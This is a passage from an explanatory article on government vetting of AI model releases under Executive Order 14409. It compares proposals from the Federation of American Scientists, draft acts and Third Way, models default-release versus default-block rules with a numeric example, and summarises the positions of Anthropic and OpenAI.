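Under a more modest plan from the Federation of American Scientists, research centres that the government funds but does not run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would help assess models under Executive Order 14409. These centres are financially independent of AI developers but depend on the agencies that sponsor them, often the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA. They could correct a technical mistake in the NSA's tests, but might hesitate to challenge a decision their sponsor cared about. The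 agencies would still make the final decision, which would be about whether a model is covered, not whether it is safe to release.

| Arrangement | Evidence it would add | If the reviewer objects | If the reviewer does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified cyber tests | Developer can still release | Developer can release |
| Federation of American Scientists | A check on those tests by federally funded centres | Agencies decide whether the model is covered | Not specified |
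| Great American AI Act draft | Audits by a licensed firm | Developer can ignore the advice | Developer can release |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, plus reports of imminent danger | Commerce Secretary can suspend the model | Developer can release |
| Third Way | A full safety evaluation before release | No release | Not specified |

The last column matters most for mandatory vetting because Sexton asks for "time-bound" decisions without saying what should happen when the time runs out. A block might expire unless the reviewer renews it, or a developer might be free to release a model if the reviewer has not responded by the deadline.

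Suppose a short-staffed reviewer can examine only a quarter of the 830 proposals that reach it in the running example. If the rest go ahead at the deadline, 16 unsafe proposals get through, compared with 20 without the reviewer, and the reviewer wrongly stops about 20 safe ones. If the rest stay blocked, only 1 unsafe proposal gets through, but about 628 safe ones are stopped. Blocking is the better default only if a wrongful approval is more than about 40 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Some people would say a catastrophic AI release is much worse than that. For ordinary models, though, letting unexamined proposals go ahead at the deadline seems preferable, as long as there are safeguards against backlogs and stalling.

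More money would make the choice of default less important, but it would not resolve every objection to a government veto. Sexton acknowledges that agencies can take years to decide while new models appear every few months, and that a future White House could use the power for reasons unrelated to safety. An expensive or secretive process would also favour large companies, which can afford to deal with officials and may help write the rules. Anthropic worked with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the executive order.

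Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, as long as a law makes the process transparent, fair and technically grounded. It complained that in June the government had stopped a model without such a process. A veto with published standards and written reasons would not prevent every political decision, but it would make unequal treatment easier to detect and challenge in court.

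OpenAI objects that a delay keeps new tools from defenders, which would apply even to a fair process. The company argues that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, giving defenders an opportunity that may shrink as models get better at attacking. Releasing a model to selected defenders first would address much of this objection, but overlooked small organisations would still have to wait.

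A veto also cannot cover every model. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that reproduced the exploit code in Anthropic's tests. Stopping an American model prevents little if an attacker can do the same damage with one already available elsewhere. This objection is much weaker for a model well ahead of its rivals, because attackers have no substitute until the rivals catch up.
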